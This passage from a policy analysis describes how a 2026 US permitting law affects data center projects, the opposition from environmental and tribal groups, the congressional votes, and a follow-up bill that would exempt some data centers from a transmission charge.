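| Approval or rule | (a) Private farmland, no federal permit | (b) Private land with wetlands to fill | (c) Federal land |
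|---|---|---|---|
| Local zoning | No change | No change | Still generally does not apply |
| State air permit | No apparent change | No apparent change | No apparent change |
| Discharge permit, if needed | Can last longer | Can last longer | Can last longer |
| Section 404 permit and Section 401 certification | Still not needed | Time limit for the Corps, narrower review by the state | Same as (b) if the project fills protected waters |
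| Endangered Species Act consultation | Still not needed | Some steps shorter, if it applies | Some steps shorter, if it applies |
| NEPA | Still does not apply | More chances of an exemption | More chances of an exemption |
| Lawsuits over federal approvals | No federal approval to challenge | 150 days to sue, and building usually continues | 150 days to sue, and building usually continues |
| Cancellation by a later administration | No federal permit to cancel | Harder | Harder |
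| Transmission charge | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The county, the state and the utility still make the main decisions about the project on the farmland. The county can still stop it by rejecting the rezoning. The developer gains if a new power line or pipeline is built sooner, and loses if FERC's charge makes grid power more expensive. A campus with its own gas plant and no grid service might avoid the charge, but would still need a state air permit.

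The law's effect at the wetland site depends on how much the developer fills. A developer who fills a third of an acre for a road could already use Nationwide Permit 39 without a new NEPA study, so the law saves that developer little time. The state's narrower role under Section 401 is probably the biggest change.

A developer who fills 12 acres for two server halls gains much more. The Corps must finish reviewing the individual permit by a deadline, and the state has less power to set conditions on the rest of the campus. Neighbors who win in court usually won't be able to stop construction while the Corps redoes its study.

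The law affects the federal site most, because the government's decision there covers the whole campus. Officials have more ways to avoid a full study, and a lease still in force after the first 150 days becomes hard for anyone to cancel. Local residents, who have no zoning hearing, also have less chance to stop the project later. But the bureau still has to comply with NEPA unless an exemption applies. An administrative board, not a judge, issued the stay in Boulder City, so the limits on courts would not by themselves have prevented it.

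BAAJA therefore fast-tracks data centers both directly and indirectly. Its general rules, which also help wind farms, mines and railways, directly affect only the minority of data centers that need a federal decision. It reaches far more of them indirectly, through power lines and pipelines. The energy news site Heatmap came to a similar view in *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). It rejected some supporters' claim that the bill would not help data centers at all, but also found that the bill was no "unqualified gift" to the industry, which now has to pay more for the grid it wants to use.

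## How the permitting law passed and why environmental groups split

Heinrich, Whitehouse, Capito and Lee presented BAAJA at a news conference in the Capitol on 30 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. President Trump signed it nine weeks later. Many of the groups behind the April letter spent those weeks trying to stop it, while Evergreen Action, the renewable energy industry and many large unions urged Congress to pass it. People on both sides wanted cleaner power and tighter control of data centers but disagreed about whether the bill would bring either.

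### The letter of 13 October

Environmental groups were already campaigning on data centers when the senators announced their deal. Heatmap's *The Data Center Backlash Is Coming for Permitting Reform* (2026) reported on 9 October that the League of Conservation Voters and the Sierra Club were about to spend $250,000 on advertisements in Washington attacking data centers that run on fossil fuels and the administration's efforts to speed them up. The Wilderness Society, a land conservation group, had just called for a moratorium on data centers on the roughly half a billion acres that the Interior Department manages.

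Four days later, 185 organizations wrote to Congress to oppose BAAJA. In *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), they called the bill a "back-door deal" for technology and fossil fuel companies. Mar Zepeda Salazar of Climate Justice Alliance also objected that the senators had announced a deal before the public could read the bill, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026).

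The October letter was narrower than the April one and more hostile to data centers.

| | April letter | October letter |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 118 organizations | 185 organizations, by the signatories' count |
| Addressed to | The four party leaders | Schumer, Jeffries and all members of Congress |
| Opposes | Any bill that would fast-track data centers | BAAJA |
| Main arguments | Eight kinds of harm from data centers | More gas plants, less public control, and costs to customers and public health |
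| Companies and projects named | xAI, Meta's Louisiana data center, Blackstone Infrastructure Partners | Kentucky Utilities, LG&E, Duke Energy, the Stratos project in Utah, the Desert Southwest expansion |
| Proposals | A separate rate class, energy reporting, environmental reviews, incentives to reuse developed land | None, apart from rejecting the bill |

The letter's addressees were a practical choice. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and needed 60 votes to end debate, so the opponents' best hope of stopping the bill was to keep Democrats united against it.

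Three of the eight groups that led the April letter were among the 12 that led this one: the Center for Biological Diversity, Climate Justice Alliance and Food & Water Watch. Earthworks and Friends of the Earth signed too. Several of the new leaders came from outside the environmental movement, including the AI Now Institute, the media policy group Free Press Action and Our Revolution, which grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. National Nurses United, which had not signed the April letter, signed this one and gave the coalition a national union. As in April, the total slightly overstates the number of groups, because the list includes a "Concerned Citizen" and some small businesses.

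Gas was one theme among many in April but became the main argument in October. Deceleration's *100+ Groups Urge Congress to Reject Rushed Data Center Approvals* (2026) quotes the April signatories' accusation that fossil fuel companies were pushing for faster approvals. The October signatories wrote that the gas capacity companies were developing for data centers had grown from about 4 gigawatts in early 2024 to more than 189. The Center for Biological Diversity repeated the figure in its press release but left out the word "developed", so a reader could think the plants already existed.

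The signatories also raised a new objection, that BAAJA would let gas plants beside data centers sell surplus power and services to the grid. The extra income would make the plants more attractive to build and could keep them running if a data center closed or never opened. This concern about emissions is reasonable, although the surplus could also ease power shortages like the one in PJM.

The signatories overstated other arguments. They wrote that the bill would make data centers "virtually impossible" to stop, but a county could still refuse a rezoning and a state could still refuse an air permit. They also wrote that the bill would bar a future administration and Congress from slowing the construction of data centers and gas plants. The bill does limit what a future administration can do, but any later Congress can amend or repeal it.

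The signatories were more justified in objecting that BAAJA did nothing to strengthen air pollution rules for on-site power plants. They cited an estimate that pollution linked to AI computing could cause more than 1,500 premature deaths a year by 2030, which is close to the roughly 1,400 implied by the central forecast of data centers' electricity use. Alongside it, they cited a much larger figure of 107,000 deaths a year from fossil fuel plants, but nearly all of those deaths are unrelated to data centers.

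### A ban on federal land

On 5 November, two days after the elections, more than 160 groups sent Congress another letter, asking members to reject BAAJA and pass H.R. 9939, the No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act. The bill's sponsor was Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat and one of the three members who voted against the House ratepayer bill. Food & Water Watch organized the letter, and eight of the groups that led the October letter also led this one.

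*More than 160 groups urge Congress to bar AI data centers* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports the signatories' figures on demand for federal land, taken from Food & Water Watch's announcement. Companies had filed at least 35 applications with the Bureau of Land Management to build data centers or supporting infrastructure, covering more than 24,000 acres in total. Developers also wanted 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, an Army base in Texas, and 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Energy Department was looking for AI developers for its sites in Idaho, South Carolina and Tennessee.

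The bureau's 35 applications cover only about one acre in 20,000 of the land the Interior Department manages. But the bureau had approved just one data center by then, so approving even a few more would be a large increase.

This letter was better targeted at BAAJA's effects than the October letter, because the law affects data centers most directly on federal land. A ban on data centers there, which Congress did not include when it passed BAAJA, would have removed much of the law's direct benefit to them without changing the provisions on power lines.

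### The elections, the polls and the leaked call

Data centers had become much less popular by the time Congress voted. In a Heatmap poll, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. The Associated Press reported that anger over data centers and electricity prices had helped Democrats who promised to rein in the industry (*House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews for energy and infrastructure*, MPR News, 2026).

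Voters also approved 46 of 47 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to a letter that energy, environmental and administrative law scholars wrote to House leaders on 24 November. The letter, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), cited the results as an argument against the bill. Before the elections, Bill McKibben, the climate author who co-founded the activist group Third Act, had said it would be "highly ironic" if Congress responded to such an election by making data centers easier to build.

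These results are good evidence that people do not want a data center nearby, but weaker evidence of what they think of BAAJA. The ballot measures were probably held where opposition was already strong. The poll was national, but pollsters asked about a data center near the respondent's home, not about power lines, lawsuits or who should pay for the grid. Someone could oppose a local data center and still support a law that charged the industry more.

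Supporters of the bill therefore cited the elections too. Heatmap noted that many winning Democrats had campaigned on protecting customers from data centers' costs, which BAAJA's sponsors said the bill would do. The bill's title also referred to affordability and jobs.

Punchbowl News obtained a transcript of a call among environmental groups. According to Heatmap, it shows that hours after the senators released BAAJA, the groups were planning to tie the bill to data centers in their public criticism. Jared Huffman of California, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, later claimed that the bill was really about data centers and the energy infrastructure to power them.

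The transcript is evidence that the bill's opponents deliberately emphasized data centers because more voters cared about them. BAAJA affects far more than data centers, and several of the opponents' most serious objections, such as the limits on lawsuits, would apply equally to a mine or a highway. But the transcript doesn't show that they made up the concern. In April, five months before this bill existed, many of the same groups had already warned about data centers in permitting bills.

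### Why environmental groups disagreed

Evergreen Action called BAAJA a "hard fought compromise" that was not perfect. It expected the industry to use less gas if power lines were built faster, whereas some opponents feared that faster permits would add to the gas boom. It argued that blocking the bill would leave developers with the same crowded grid and the same reason to build their own gas plants. It also cited the higher charge for data centers and decades of failed attempts at reform.

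The October signatories rejected the argument about gas. They wrote that the bill would not speed up clean energy, because developers could build gas plants quickly and utilities had strong financial reasons to prefer them. Earthjustice's objection was harder to answer. It wanted the grid reforms but thought Congress had given up too much for them. The law scholars similarly supported building clean energy and power lines quickly, but called the likely emissions savings "modest" and the damage to environmental law permanent.

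How much clean energy the law brings depends partly on who carries it out. The administration had halted five offshore wind farms the previous December, and BAAJA leaves much to federal agencies, from writing transmission rules to deciding on individual permits. House Democratic leaders said the bill "fails to guarantee in law" that the administration would follow through on low-carbon projects, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Renewable energy companies saw the same history as a reason to favor the bill, because it would protect their existing permits.

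The two sides also disagreed about a new right for developers to sue the government. According to the law scholars' letter, a developer could recover 50 to 100 percent of its construction costs from taxpayers by showing a substantial rise in permit denials for its type of project. On a $2 billion gas plant, that would be $1 billion to $2 billion. The rule might help solar developers while Trump is president, but it could help gas developers under a later president who wanted to limit fossil fuels. The risk of large payments might then discourage officials from denying permits for gas projects.

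Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who once served on an oil company's board, thought gas would gain more. Common Dreams quoted her as saying the bill seemed "structurally designed to lock in and subsidize natural gas" for years. It also reported that John Podesta, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden on climate and energy, and other mainstream Democrats were asking the sponsors to amend the bill.

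Some of the disagreement probably came from what each organization does. Earthjustice has 240 lawyers and says it has brought over 80 lawsuits against the Trump administration and won 85 percent of those that courts have decided. A shorter deadline for lawsuits and weaker remedies directly hurt a group like that. Evergreen Action mainly designs and promotes climate policy, so it had more to gain from new rules for the grid and less to lose from limits on lawsuits. Wind and solar companies are also developers, so they benefit when lawsuits against them fail.

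Unions split much as they had over data centers in general. The AFL-CIO (the largest US union federation) and many industrial unions supported the bill, as Geman (2026) reported in *The House sent a bill to President Trump's desk*. The League of Conservation Voters, which had signed the April letter, and the NAACP opposed the bill.

Some critics wanted Congress to amend the bill rather than reject it. On 16 November, 88 organizations sent a letter asking for provisions they considered harmful to be removed, according to America the Beautiful for All's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Passed the Senate* (2026). The coalition, which works on land and ocean conservation, opposed the bill "as written". Some of these groups might have accepted a version that kept the power line provisions and dropped the limits on courts, but Republicans had wanted those limits since the SPEED Act.

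### Tribal objections

Tribal organizations had a separate reason to oppose the bill. Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires federal agencies to consult tribes about historic sites that matter to the tribes. According to *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate* (Huntington, 2026), BAAJA removes the duty to consult tribes on certain projects.

Consultation matters most outside reservations. If a company wants to run a pipeline past a burial ground on ancestral land that a tribe no longer owns, the tribe usually has no zoning power there. Section 106 requires officials to consult the tribe before they decide, and they may then move the route, but the tribe cannot veto the pipeline. Without consultation, officials might not know the site is there.

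The National Congress of American Indians, the All Pueblo Council of Governors and several regional tribal associations opposed the change. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove it, which failed, though he says 36 other senators supported it. Senator Alex Padilla, also a California Democrat, warned that the bill could allow the destruction of sacred places "without adequate legal recourse" for the people who rely on them.

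After the Senate vote, Wizipan Garriot, who heads the Indigenous rights group NDN Collective, asked the House to leave permitting reform to the next Congress and involve tribal leaders from the start. In the House, the co-chairs of the Congressional Native American Caucus, Republican Tom Cole of Oklahoma and Democrat Sharice Davids of Kansas, proposed an amendment to protect tribal interests. Any change to the bill would have sent it back to the Senate with only weeks left in the session, and the House passed it unchanged.

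Supporters of BAAJA pointed to faster power line construction when environmental groups raised concerns about gas, and to higher charges for data centers when consumer groups raised concerns about electricity bills. Neither measure addresses a tribe's objection that officials can now approve some projects without consulting it.

### The votes in Congress

The Senate first voted on the bill six days after the elections. By then, Republican leaders had a deadline because Democrats would take control in January. If the bill did not pass before the session ended, it would have to start again under new leaders.

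| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Senate, first vote to end debate | 73–25 |
| 16 November | Senate, second vote to end debate | 70–27 |
| 19 November | Senate, final passage | 62–33 |
| 1 December | House, to open debate | 213–210 |
| 1 December | House, final passage | 249–176 |

The Senate figures come from Johansson (2026), *Senate Permitting Bill*. Opponents had their best chance to block the bill in the votes to end debate, where they needed 41 senators but never got more than 27. Support fell by eight votes between the second procedural vote and final passage, which suggests some senators were willing to let the bill pass but not to vote for it.

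Fifteen members of the Democratic caucus voted for the bill, and 31 Democrats and two Republicans voted against it. Henderson (2026), in *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House*, counts 14 Democrats in favor, probably because one of the 15 is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. Republicans could not have reached the 60 votes needed to end debate without those 15 members.

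The House voted nearly along party lines to open debate. Jared Golden of Maine, who had co-sponsored the SPEED Act, was the only Democrat in favor, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026). Final passage was less partisan, with 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and one independent voting for the bill and 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans voting against it.

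Democrats also decided the outcome in the House. If the 46 Democrats who voted for the bill had voted no, it would have lost, 203 to 222. Only 11 Democrats had voted for the SPEED Act a year earlier. There was more in BAAJA for Democrats, including new power lines, protection for renewable energy permits and a charge on data centers. More Republicans voted against BAAJA than against the SPEED Act, which only one had opposed.

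During the debate, Bruce Westerman, the SPEED Act's Republican sponsor, challenged members who had talked about affordability to vote for the bill. Huffman called it "the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history". Other Democrats objected to what the administration might use it to build. Frank Pallone of New Jersey feared an immigration detention center in his state, and Brittany Pettersen of Colorado said the bill would advance Trump's plans for drilling and data centers on public land.

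Trump signed the bill on 3 December. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) called it the biggest overhaul of federal permitting for energy and infrastructure in decades.

### What the four leaders did

The April signatories had asked four people to keep data center fast-tracking out of permitting reform. Three of them helped pass BAAJA.

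Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who controlled the schedule, brought the bill to the floor right after the elections. In the House, Mike Johnson wanted to pass it before Democrats took control. He argued that it would strengthen the economy and help the United States compete with China. Neither had been a likely ally for the bill's opponents, since Republican leaders had supported faster permitting all along.

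Chuck Schumer mattered more to the opponents. On the day of the first Senate vote, environmental groups made a last attempt to get him to hold up BAAJA, according to Common Dreams' *Green Groups Boost Pressure on Schumer to Block Permitting Bill* (2026). He voted for it. The groups had an argument for waiting, since Democrats had just won an election and would have more power to write a better bill in January. But a new bill would still have needed Trump's signature, and it might have lost the support of the Republicans who had agreed to the power line provisions.

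Hakeem Jeffries and the other House Democratic leaders voted against the permitting bill. Jeffries said some of the changes to NEPA had "gone way too far". Nearly four in five House Democrats voted no, but the House passed the bill. In the Senate, the Democratic leader supported it, but about two-thirds of the Democratic caucus members who voted were against it.

The April request failed mainly because senators had combined faster approvals with measures many Democrats wanted. The signatories had warned about provisions hidden in must-pass bills, but BAAJA passed as a permitting bill after months of public argument. The law scholars still complained that Congress had skipped the hearings and committee work that a 614-page bill needed.

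Earthjustice (2026) changed its approach the day after the House vote, promising to defend the parts of the law that help clean energy and to fight the gas plants and data centers it expects the law to encourage. Its lawyers will also try to influence how courts and agencies interpret the text. Geman notes that lobbyists will now compete over the rules that FERC, the Interior Department and other agencies must write, including what data centers pay to use the grid.

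### The exemption in S. 5848

On 3 December, within hours of the signing, Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the Senate to pass S. 5848, which would change that payment rule, by unanimous consent, and nobody objected. Brad Johnson (2026) reports in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* that the bill started as a package of late technical changes that senators meant to add to BAAJA before they passed it. His article appeared on Hill Heat, a climate politics site that opposed the law.

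The disputed part would exempt some data centers from BAAJA's special transmission charge. According to a Bloomberg report that Johnson quotes, the exemption is for those that "primarily provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications-related services". On a narrow reading, it would cover phone and cable companies' network hubs, which contain a lot of computing equipment but which few people would consider AI data centers.

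Earthjustice thinks the exemption might cover much more. In an analysis of the proposal from November, it wrote that the effect was uncertain but that the exclusion could reach:

- cloud services, such as Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud;
- data centers that run AI models for users, such as ChatGPT and Claude;
- facilities for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

The concern comes largely from the term "information services". In US telecommunications law, that term covers services that store, process or retrieve information over a network, which includes most cloud computing. If FERC and the courts gave it the same meaning here, a company could argue that a data center answering chatbot requests qualifies. The argument would be weaker for a data center that only trains AI models, because training does not provide a service to anyone over the network. Many large campuses do both,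 so the outcome would also depend on how FERC decides what a facility "primarily" does.

Exempting even a single site could make a large difference. In the earlier example of a 500-megawatt campus, the strictest version of the charge cost the data center $43 million a year more than the ordinary rate. If the campus qualified for the exemption and paid the ordinary rate, the household's transmission cost would be $186 a year instead of $143. That would still be less than before the data center arrived, but the household would lose most of the saving BAAJA's supporters had promised.

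S. 5848 also has provisions that some of BAAJA's critics might like. It would let FERC require companies to restore land after building a power line, and would set basic standards for how they deal with landowners. It would also use the same test to decide whether federally funded projects need review under NEPA and the National Historic Preservation Act. For most of them, both reviews would be required only if a federal agency had "predominant control and responsibility". The National Congress of American Indians had already said the November version did not resolve its objections.

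Food & Water Watch is asking House members to reject S. 5848. House leaders have put the bill on the calendar for bills that need a two-thirds majority, and a vote is likely on Tuesday, 8 December. The bill amends BAAJA, which won only 59 percent of the House vote, so it will need support from some members who opposed that law.
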